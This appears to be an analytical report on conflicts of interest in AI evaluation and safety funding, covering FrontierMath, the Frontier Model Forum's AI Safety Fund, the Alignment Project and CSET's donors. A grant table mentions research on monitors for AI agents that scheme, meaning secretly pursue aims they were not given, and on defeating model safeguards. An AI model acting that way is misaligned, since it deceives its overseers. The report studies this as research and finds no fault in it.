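The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw left 240 under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
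- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

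Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made repeat checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

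Duflo and colleagues considered whether regulatory capture could explain that cluster. A captured regulator might have set the limit just above what the plants already emitted, in which case the auditors would have been telling the truth. The repeat checks ruled this out, because they found real emissions spread widely on both sides of the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to call a reading compliant at a plant under the new system. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain that difference, so the terms of the work must have changed what auditors reported.

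About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. This estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls by almost half if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The researchers kept those readings because the plants had records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits led only the worst polluters to clean up, probably because the regulator was unlikely to act against the others. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

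The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central pool paid the auditor but the plant still chose the auditor, the plant could keep looking for a lenient one. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But other things could have changed then, and the researchers treat this evidence as weaker than the rest.

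The regulator later adopted much of the design. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* dates the reform to 2015 and reports that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors. 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, adds that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. The original study tentatively estimated the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, based on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

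AI evaluation differs from this in several ways. An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, whereas a regulator can order a factory to admit an auditor it did not choose. Two evaluators may also disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, while two laboratories can measure the same particles with the same equipment. Finally, the Gujarat auditors seem to have cheated deliberately, and a reform that stops people inventing numbers might do less to correct an honest evaluator's unconscious bias towards a client. Repeat checks should help with both problems, because a second team with nothing at stake would make the same judgements afresh.

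### Experiments on disclosure

Arrangements like Gujarat's are rare. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market in which the audited party did not directly hire its auditor. The common remedy for a conflict of interest is disclosure, which Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call the one constant across very different policies.

Disclosure helps researchers and journalists. Researchers could measure the funding effect in drug trials only because the trials named their sponsors. A journalist who knows that a developer paid for a report can ask to see the contract. Disclosure is also supposed to protect ordinary readers. Cain argues that it can do so only if readers can estimate how much the conflict has influenced the advice and correct for it, and only if the disclosure does not cause new problems that they fail to correct.

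Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported an experiment in which these conditions failed. Cain's dissertation gives the details. The researchers assigned 147 students to be either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, worth $18.16 on average, and earned more the closer they came. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators written suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and for half of these advisers, the advice sheet disclosed the incentive to the estimator in bold.

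| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

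Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict suggested $4 more per jar when estimators knew about the conflict than when they did not. Estimators who knew gave the advice somewhat less weight, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their errors grew by about $1.50. Their earnings also fell, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

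The researchers offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is strategic, in that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it further to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which an adviser feels freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Cain and Banker later found that people who learn of an adviser's conflict can feel pressure to follow the advice anyway, because refusing it would look like an accusation, though the pressure eases when they can decline in private.

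The coin-jar experiment was an imperfect test because people tended to underestimate the coins, so inflated advice sometimes made their estimates more accurate. Estimators whose advisers had an undisclosed conflict did no worse than those whose advisers had none. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four real houses. They had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so an adviser could gain or lose a reputation. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when they did not disclose it and about $255,000 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, and in the right direction, but disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

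Even a blunt warning may not help much. In another study that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

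Cain and Banker describe three lines of work in which other researchers found that disclosure can reduce bias. Koch and Schmidt found that it helps when listeners get feedback and advisers can form reputations, Church and Kuang when listeners can punish bad advice, and Sah when a strong professional norm puts the client first. Cain and Banker reply that the experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's study, for example, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer, and many gave advice outside it, so feedback often exposed a plain lie. A real adviser whose advice proves wrong can usually say that the question was difficult. The reply is persuasive about the experiments it covers, though Cain is defending his own earlier results. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) used the coin-jar task again, with advisers who had a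 reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

The results on both sides are consistent if disclosure helps mainly when the audience can find out that the adviser was wrong. AI evaluations vary a lot in how easily readers can check them. When an evaluator publishes its test questions and the model's answers, specialists and rival companies can look for mistakes, and they can use a funding disclosure to decide where to look. But if the evaluator reports only that an unreleased model seemed safe, readers have little to check, much like the student who had ten seconds to look at the jar. The social pressure should matter less for published reports, since readers don't have to reject the advice in front of the person who gave it.

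### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a mathematics test that later led to a dispute over what Epoch had disclosed and when. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems were new and unpublished, so that they could not already be in a model's training data. Leading models at the time solved fewer than 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%.

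The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor then complained online that the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing it earlier.

According to Epoch AI's own account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before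 the November launch and received before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a partner but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

The mathematicians' case is different from the public's. Epoch AI says the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Many did not know, and Epoch AI accepts that it should have told them more systematically. A mathematician who objects to helping a company improve its models could have declined if told before writing a problem, but could do little if told afterwards.

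Epoch AI had a conflict of interest because it was measuring the models of OpenAI, which had paid it and later commissioned harder problems. It also needed OpenAI's permission to share its own benchmark. Neither account shows that Epoch AI made the test easier for OpenAI or altered a score.

OpenAI's access to the answers matters more for the o3 result than the payment does. If a company trains a model on the solutions, the model's score may reflect memory rather than mathematical ability. A company can also gain an advantage without training on them, such as by testing several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best one. None of this shows that OpenAI did either. But readers who knew about the access could have asked OpenAI about these possibilities, while knowing only about the sponsorship would have given them no reason to consider them.

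The 50 held-back solutions give outsiders a partial check. If a model did much better on the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI had than on the other 50, and the two sets were equally hard, that would suggest the access had helped. But the check can detect only a large advantage. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the sets could easily be chance, so the comparison would probably not reveal that access had raised a score from 20% to 25%.

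Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both without waiting for someone to ask. Its current list of funders and clients is much fuller than what the public had in 2024. As of October 2026, Epoch AI lists this work for frontier developers:

| Developer | Work | Year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing the FrontierMath benchmark | 2024/25 |
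| OpenAI | An audit of FrontierMath's data, and a verifier for a set of open problems | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report | 2024/25 |
| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Testing an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath | 2026 |
| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark | 2024 |

Epoch AI has several competing clients, so it depends less on any one of them, but it has a conflict of interest with each. Among FrontierMath's other funders, Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark, and Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of the open problems that December.

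The list gives no prices for paid work, and Epoch AI says the list may also leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI has separately committed to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, with no minimum value. A $25,000 contract to test a developer's model could therefore be missing from the list, and a reader would have to look for it in the published results.

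## A grant fund paid for by the companies whose models it helps test

Epoch AI's conflict of interest over FrontierMath came from a contract with one company. A pooled fund can reduce this dependence, because an evaluator whose findings embarrass one donor has less to fear from that donor. But all the donors may dislike the same finding, so the evaluator's independence also depends heavily on whom the fund's administrator answers to. An outside institute first ran the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, but the Forum itself, the companies' industry body, has run it since 2025.

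### The fund under the Meridian Institute

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Frontier Model Forum's later lists name Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt. The Meridian Institute was to administer the fund with help from an advisory committee. The Forum planned for the committee to include experts from AI companies, independent experts and people with grant-making experience. So the industry had some say in the fund even under an outside administrator, although the Forum did not specify whether the committee could block a grant.

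The fund gave its 2024 grants to researchers it had invited, without an open competition. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* reports that Meridian also limited the money to research on deployed models, meaning versions already in use. A team that studies a public model can usually buy access like any other customer, so it depends less on the developer's goodwill than a team that tests a model before release. But the limit also kept the fund out of pre-release testing, where a finding can still change whether or how a company launches a model.

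Open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content followed in late 2024. The biosecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. It listed eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, plans for feedback from other researchers, the team's qualifications, ethics, equity and the accessibility of the results. For accessibility, the fund asked applicants to favour open release and justify any limit on access. It also told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not disqualify a proposal.

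That promise protects critics who want to study one of the four chosen topics, but not researchers whose topics were left out. For example, an economist who wanted to measure how many jobs the donors' models had displaced had no obvious call for proposals to respond to. The four topics are serious, and a small fund has to choose, but a donor can shape a field through the choice of questions even without influencing the answers.

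### What changed in June 2025

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it would close, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself. The Forum is a trade association that runs on fees from its member companies. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it does not lobby, and representatives of its members make up the board that oversees it. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members:

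| Company | Board member's job | Is the company a named donor to the fund? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML | No |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs | Yes |
| Google | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance | No |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer | Yes |
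| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy | Yes |

The four corporate donors hold four of the six board seats, and the philanthropic donors hold none. Amazon and Meta, which are not on the fund's donor list, now hold the other two and help oversee the body that runs the fund. Most of the board members work on policy or public affairs. Such jobs include managing how governments see the company, and a published finding about a dangerous model can make that harder.

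None of this shows that the board picks grantees. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, leads its daily work, and he could leave the scoring of proposals to outside scientists. But in 2024, a company that wanted to steer the fund had to persuade an institute it did not control. Since the handover, the people who run the fund have worked for an organisation that the companies pay for and oversee. In 2024 the Forum described the fund as "administered independently". On its current page, *AI Safety Fund*, it still describes the research as independent, but no longer the administration.

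In the Gujarat pollution experiment, by contrast, the plants had no part in running the pool that paid their auditors.

The grants that the Forum announced in December 2025 span the two arrangements. Biosecurity proposals were due on 20 January 2025, when Meridian was still in charge, but the Forum made the awards ten months later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a "rigorous review process" that chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. It does not identify the reviewers or state how far Meridian had got before it handed over. How the Forum spends the remaining money will be the clearest test of the new arrangement. The Forum plans to fund narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security, but it has not published criteria for deciding which bottlenecks are urgent.

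### How the published sums fit together

The Forum has put the fund's size at "over $10 million" since 2023, but reports $12 million in its annual report. The lower figure may have been the opening commitment, with later gifts added to it, but the Forum has not explained the difference. Even $12 million is small for the field, but it is four times the Forum's operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

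| Round | Recipients | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | $4 million | about $333,000 |
| 2025 | 11 | over $5.2 million | about $473,000 |
| Both | 23 grants | over $9.2 million | about $400,000 |

In the same annual report, Meserole writes that the Forum allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. That is up to about $800,000 more than the total of the two rounds. Administration costs or money set aside for later projects could account for the gap. The Forum also mentions direct funding to grantees, which his figure may or may not include. If the fund did raise $12 million, it had at most about $2.8 million left after the 2025 grants, before running costs.

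### Recipients that test AI models

The Forum named all 11 recipients of the 2025 grants. At least seven of the projects test AI models, measure what people can do with them, or build tools for that work.

| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming by AI agents, using only what an outsider can observe |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety measures and the people trying to defeat them |
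| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Faculty AI | Automated attempts to draw dangerous biological help out of models |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark, and a study of how much AI improves what people can do |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| Morgan State University | How well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |

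"Scheming" here means that an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers or users did not give it.

Apollo Research and SecureBio have the most complicated position, because they are also third-party evaluators that work with frontier developers outside the fund. The same developer can therefore give them access to its models and donate to a fund that supports them. SecureBio has also received the fund's support more than once, as has Nemesys Insights, which earlier built a benchmark on bacterial threats. An organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to care whether the administrator liked its last report.

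That reason is stronger for some recipients than for others. An average grant from the 2025 round would be less than 2% of the commitments that FAR.AI reported for that year, but it could determine whether a university team's project happens.

### From a grant to the Virology Capabilities Test

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio completed in early 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. It measures how well an AI model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. Much of the knowledge needed to solve these problems comes from hands-on lab work, and lacking it may be part of what stops an amateur with a textbook from doing dangerous work.

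The test has 322 questions, which include original photographs and microscope images. A question might show cells that died unexpectedly and ask which step of the procedure probably went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum says that experts validated the questions and that the dataset is available to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

In *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues compared the models' scores on the test with those of virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on SecureBio's virology questions in the safety documents they publish with new models.

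A written test cannot establish how dangerous a model is, because the person asking may lack the skill, equipment or materials to correct a mistake even after the model spots it in a photograph. But the result made it much harder to argue that models only repeat what a search engine would find, because the virologists could use search engines too.

The finding was mostly awkward for OpenAI, because a fund it had helped pay for produced evidence that an OpenAI product could outdo specialists at a task with obvious potential for misuse. Anyone who wanted tighter controls on releases could quote it. But a drug company could also take a high score as a sign that the model would make a good laboratory assistant. The subject suits the Forum, whose stated focus is on severe threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The donors also got a shared test that each would otherwise have had to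 build or buy.

The awkwardness counts in the fund's favour, but only a little. The Forum picked this project out of 23 grants to feature in its annual report, and the report could have looked the same if another grantee had softened a conclusion or quietly dropped a test. More importantly, SecureBio finished the work before the Forum took over, so the test is evidence about the fund under Meridian. The 2025 biosecurity grants were for projects of a year or less, so the first results under the Forum's management should appear around the end of 2026.

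The other project in the annual report shows why later results may be hard to judge. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models can help with bacterial weapons. Publication was still awaiting an "information hazard review", a check on whether releasing the material would itself help an attacker. The Forum does not state who carries out the review. In March 2025 it had also proposed sorting information from biological safety tests into groups for the public, for trusted experts and for keeping private. There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret, but a company could give the same reasons for burying an embarrassing result, and outsiders would have no way to tell the difference. Using a reviewer with no ties to the donors would help with this problem.

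### Who decides at two other jointly funded bodies

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total reached £27 million. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million, or about 21%.

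More than 800 applicants sought grants in the project's only round so far. The UK AI Security Institute assessed them all on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped them improve their proposals and sent the revised versions to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects received funding.

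A government body runs this process, but donors can take part in it. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, provides for a final assessment by a panel independent of the staff who helped the applicants. It also lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and the final decisions are based on these reviews. A company could therefore have marked down a proposal for reasons the applicant never saw. It is not public whether any company did so or how much its score would have counted.

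OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the existing selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can go ahead. This is plausible because full applications had been due four months before OpenAI joined. But the statement covers only OpenAI. Anthropic was a funder from the start, under rules that let funders score applications.

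The conflict of interest is also milder than in the AI Safety Fund, because much of this research does not assess anyone's product. For example, one grant supports economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI. A disappointing result from them would not embarrass Microsoft in particular. However, the UK AI Security Institute, which administers the grants, also tests frontier models, and it advertises "priority access to top models" to potential staff on its page *The Alignment Project*. That work gives it a reason to stay on good terms with some of its donors. The institute had planned another round for summer 2026, but it later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

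The Youth AI Safety Institute, which opened in May 2026, does its own testing of AI products that children use, so it does not choose grantees. It belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit known for rating films, games and apps for parents. Common Sense Media (2026) confirmed at the launch that the institute's funders included Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several investors. The Bezos Family Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation have since joined them. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* that the budget is $20 million a year.

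Common Sense Media says on the institute's website that some funders make products it tests. It claims complete editorial independence and sole responsibility for its standards and evaluations. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders from the board of advisers. This policy is stricter than the AI Safety Fund's 2023 plan, which reserved a place for company experts.

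Before the institute opened, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". Those ratings show that it was willing to criticise these products, but not how it will behave now that their makers, or a foundation tied to one of them, help pay for the testing. Bruce Reed, who leads its AI work, told Hendrix that funders have no say in the tests or in what gets published, and that the companies it rates yell at it "all the time". The earlier ratings also give outsiders a baseline, so if ChatGPT's rating improves, they can ask which of the earlier faults OpenAI fixed.

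| Body | Who runs it | Who chooses the projects or tests | Published role of company donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 to mid-2025 | The Meridian Institute | Meridian, with an advisory committee | Company experts on the advisory committee |
| AI Safety Fund, since mid-2025 | The Frontier Model Forum | Reviewers whom the Forum has not named | Four of six seats on the Forum's board |
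| Alignment Project | The UK AI Security Institute | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Each funder may score applications by its own criteria |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Common Sense Media | The institute | None, and the board of advisers excludes funders' staff |

Under the groups' formal rules, donors have the least say in decisions at the Youth AI Safety Institute and now have the most at the AI Safety Fund. But a donor with no vote can still decline to give again, and the Youth AI Safety Institute will need another $20 million next year.

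### What nobody outside the fund can check

The Forum has not published how much each donor gave to the AI Safety Fund, so the four companies may have provided nearly all of the $12 million or well under half of it. The fund can accurately be described as "partly funded by AI companies", but dropping "partly" would leave out half of the named donors and might exaggerate the industry's share. The Forum's tax returns are unlikely to show who gave what, because a trade association does not have to name its contributors in them.

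The Forum's announcements also leave out the amounts of individual grants. The Forum has not said how much the fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, so outsiders cannot work out what share of SecureBio's income came from the fund that year. The fund listed eight selection criteria for its biosecurity call, but the list does not show how much weight each one carried, who did the scoring or whether anyone could overrule the scores. The 2024 grants had no open competition, and the public record does not show why the fund approached those 12 recipients and not others.

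The grant terms matter most for the findings. The AI Safety Fund required applicants to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign its standard grant agreement. Neither the biosecurity call nor the award announcements mention whether the fund or its donors may read results before publication, ask for changes or delay release. A 30-day review for dangerous biological detail would be a reasonable safeguard, but an unlimited right to withhold consent would let a donor prevent publication. Any recipient could show which of these powers it accepted by publishing its agreement, unless the agreement forbids disclosure.

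## The funding of a large US policy centre

The AI Safety Fund has also given money to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET advises officials, so a donor that influenced its advice would be closer to changing a law than a donor that influenced an evaluator's test results. One philanthropy has supplied most of CSET's money, and AI companies did not appear on CSET's donor list until 2024.

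### What CSET produces and who uses it

CSET opened in early 2019 as a think tank within Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. It studies AI, computer chips, cybersecurity and biotechnology, often with a focus on China. CSET (2023) reported 63 full-time staff that year, more than 50 reports, more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies to Congress and other official bodies. It also translates Chinese policy documents and runs free data tools, including an archive of AI laws and standards called AGORA. A small grants programme pays for technical research elsewhere. One of its grantees, the nonprofit OpenMined, helped Anthropic and the UK government run a joint testing exercise in 2024.

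CSET's audience includes congressional committees, the Pentagon and the White House. By 2021, former employees were working at the National Security Council and in Congress, according to CSET. The centre believes that its early research on chip supply chains contributed to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded chip factories in the United States. It also says that a Biden administration order on investment in Chinese technology reflected some of the policies in a CSET report. Officials may have reached the same conclusions without CSET, but lawmakers clearly listen to it, so it matters who funds its work.

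### Open Philanthropy's three grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid to start CSET. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. It added $8 million for general support in January 2021. A third grant, of $38.92 million over three years, followed in August 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, bringing the total to $101.92 million. In 2021 CSET announced an increase of $42 million. That figure matches neither the August grant nor the sum of that year's two grants, and the announcement does not explain the difference.

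Open Philanthropy hoped that well-advised officials would handle AI more safely. It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. One of its doubts about the grant was that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring about regulation too early, which it thought could do harm. It expected CSET to share this caution.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. He left for the White House, but Open Philanthropy still made the August 2021 grant under his successor, Dewey Murdick. The two organisations are also linked through Helen Toner, who worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped found CSET. She became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025.

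### The donor list

CSET's *Funding Policy* sorts donors into tiers by how much they have given. This was the list in late September 2026, leaving out two anonymous donors:

| Tier | Companies and bodies they fund | Other donors |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000,000 or more | None | Open Philanthropy |
| $1,000,000 to $9,999,999 | Google.org | Craig Falls, Musk Foundation, NobleReach Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, William and Flora Hewlett Foundation |
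| $500,000 to $999,999 | None | Diller – von Furstenberg Foundation |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | AI Safety Fund | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Effective Giving, Rob Granieri Fund, Rockefeller Foundation, Smith Richardson Foundation |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | Apple, Google Research, Leidos, Microsoft, Scale AI | Chao Family, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, National Science Foundation, Schmidt Sciences |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | Domino Data Lab, Forterra, Nvidia | Richard Danzig, Timothy McDonald |

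Google.org is Google's charitable arm. Leidos and Forterra are defence contractors, Scale AI prepares data for training models, and Domino Data Lab sells data-science software.

The page lists donations in ranges, without dates. Its top tier starts at $10 million, so readers can tell only that Open Philanthropy gave at least that much, which is about a tenth of the real figure. CSET's 2023 list was more informative because its top tier started at $100 million.

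CSET's annual reports show roughly when AI companies began giving. The 2023 donor list includes none. The AI Safety Fund, Google Research and Microsoft first appear in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). CSET (2026) lists only gifts made in 2025, from donors including Google.org, Apple and Nvidia. Scale AI is in neither of the later reports, so it probably gave in 2026. The timing fits a promise in Murdick's 2023 letter to supporters that CSET would diversify its funding. As it has come to rely less on one philanthropy, CSET has taken money from companies whose products it writes about.

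Funders' own records can fill some of the remaining gaps. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, for example, lists a $275,000 grant to CSET on 26 October 2024. A similar entry from Google.org would remove most of the uncertainty about corporate money.

### How large the companies' share is

Adding up the bottom of each donor's tier gives the least the companies could have given, and adding up the top gives the most.

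| Donors | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Google.org | $1,000,000 | $9,999,999 |
| AI Safety Fund | $200,000 | $499,999 |
| Apple, Google Research, Leidos, Microsoft and Scale AI | $75,000 | $999,995 |
| Domino Data Lab, Forterra and Nvidia | $7,500 | $44,997 |
| All of the above | $1,282,500 | $11,544,990 |
| Share of the $101.92 million | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| All of the above plus the Musk Foundation | $2,282,500 | $21,544,989 |
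| Share of the $101.92 million | 2.2% | 21.1% |

The companies, Google.org and the AI Safety Fund together gave between about $1.28 million and $11.5 million, or roughly 1% to 11% of what Open Philanthropy gave in its three grants. Their share of CSET's total income would be smaller, since other foundations and individuals also gave. These figures include the AI Safety Fund's gift as corporate money, although philanthropies also pay into that fund.

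Google.org's tier accounts for $9 million of the $10.3 million difference between the two totals. The tiers appear inconsistent for at least one funder, Forterra, which is in the $2,500 to $14,999 tier on the web page but in a $15,000 to $99,999 tier for 2025 alone. Moving Forterra to the higher tier would barely change the totals.

Counting the Musk Foundation nearly doubles both ends of the range. The upper end is probably too high, because CSET's 2023 list put the foundation in a tier capped at $6 million, and the foundation is not among the 2025 donors. If it gave nothing after 2023, the maximum share is about 17%.

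It is hard to decide whether the Musk Foundation's gift belongs in the total. The foundation is a charity, legally separate from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. The gift may also predate xAI, since the 2023 list covers every year since CSET opened. But Musk has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and a gift from his charity could earn as much goodwill as one from his company.

If every charity whose founder has a stake in a frontier developer counted as industry, nearly all of CSET's funding would be industry money, because Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested early in Anthropic. That label would hide the difference between a company's donation and a philanthropist's. It is better to give the total with and without the Musk Foundation and to name the foundation each time.

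Past totals also understate how much companies matter to CSET now. Open Philanthropy is not on the list of 2025 gifts, and its earlier grants were meant to last until 2025. That year's largest donors were Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, both listed in an open-ended tier of $1 million or more. If each gave exactly $1 million, companies and Google.org supplied between 17% and 48% of the year's gifts. The share would be higher if Google.org gave more than that, and lower if Falls did. These percentages are not shares of CSET's budget, because it may still have been spending older grants. But a centre deciding whether to publish something its donors might dislike is likely to think more about next year's donors than about a grant from 2019.

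### CSET's safeguards

CSET has published several rules meant to protect its research. An outsider can check only parts of them.

| Safeguard | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| CSET chooses topics from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas | The topics it publishes on, but not the ideas it drops |
| Staff declare outside interests in an internal register, which CSET reviews regularly and when new projects start | Nothing, since the register is internal |
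| Staff with a conflict may have to withdraw from a project | Very little, unless CSET mentions the withdrawal |
| Reports may carry extra disclosures | The disclosures that appear, but not whether any are missing |
| Georgetown's Financial Conflict of Interest Policy applies to CSET | The university's rules, but not how it applies them to a particular researcher |

Most of these rules deal with employees' private interests, such as owning Nvidia stock. They do less to address the centre's interest in keeping a large donor, which every analyst shares. CSET says it accepts money only from parties that respect its intellectual independence, but it does not state in its funding policy whether a donor may read a draft or comment on it before publication.

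Companies can also pay to join CSET Forum, a membership programme. CSET offers members early access to reports and, at some levels, private briefings and dinners with its leaders. Membership gives a company more chances than an ordinary reader has to put its case to the researchers, but no right to change a report. CSET does not list the fees on its public page.

General support is another kind of safeguard, because CSET could spend Open Philanthropy's two 2021 grants on whatever it thought most useful, whereas a donor who pays for one report can refuse to pay for the next. Murdick made this argument in 2021, crediting the centre's funding with freeing researchers from short-term deliverables.

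### Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* argued that Open Philanthropy had gained wide influence over US AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given tens of millions of dollars to researchers at CSET, the RAND Corporation and other think tanks. It was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Some of the fellows worked for senators drafting AI legislation. US law allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way.

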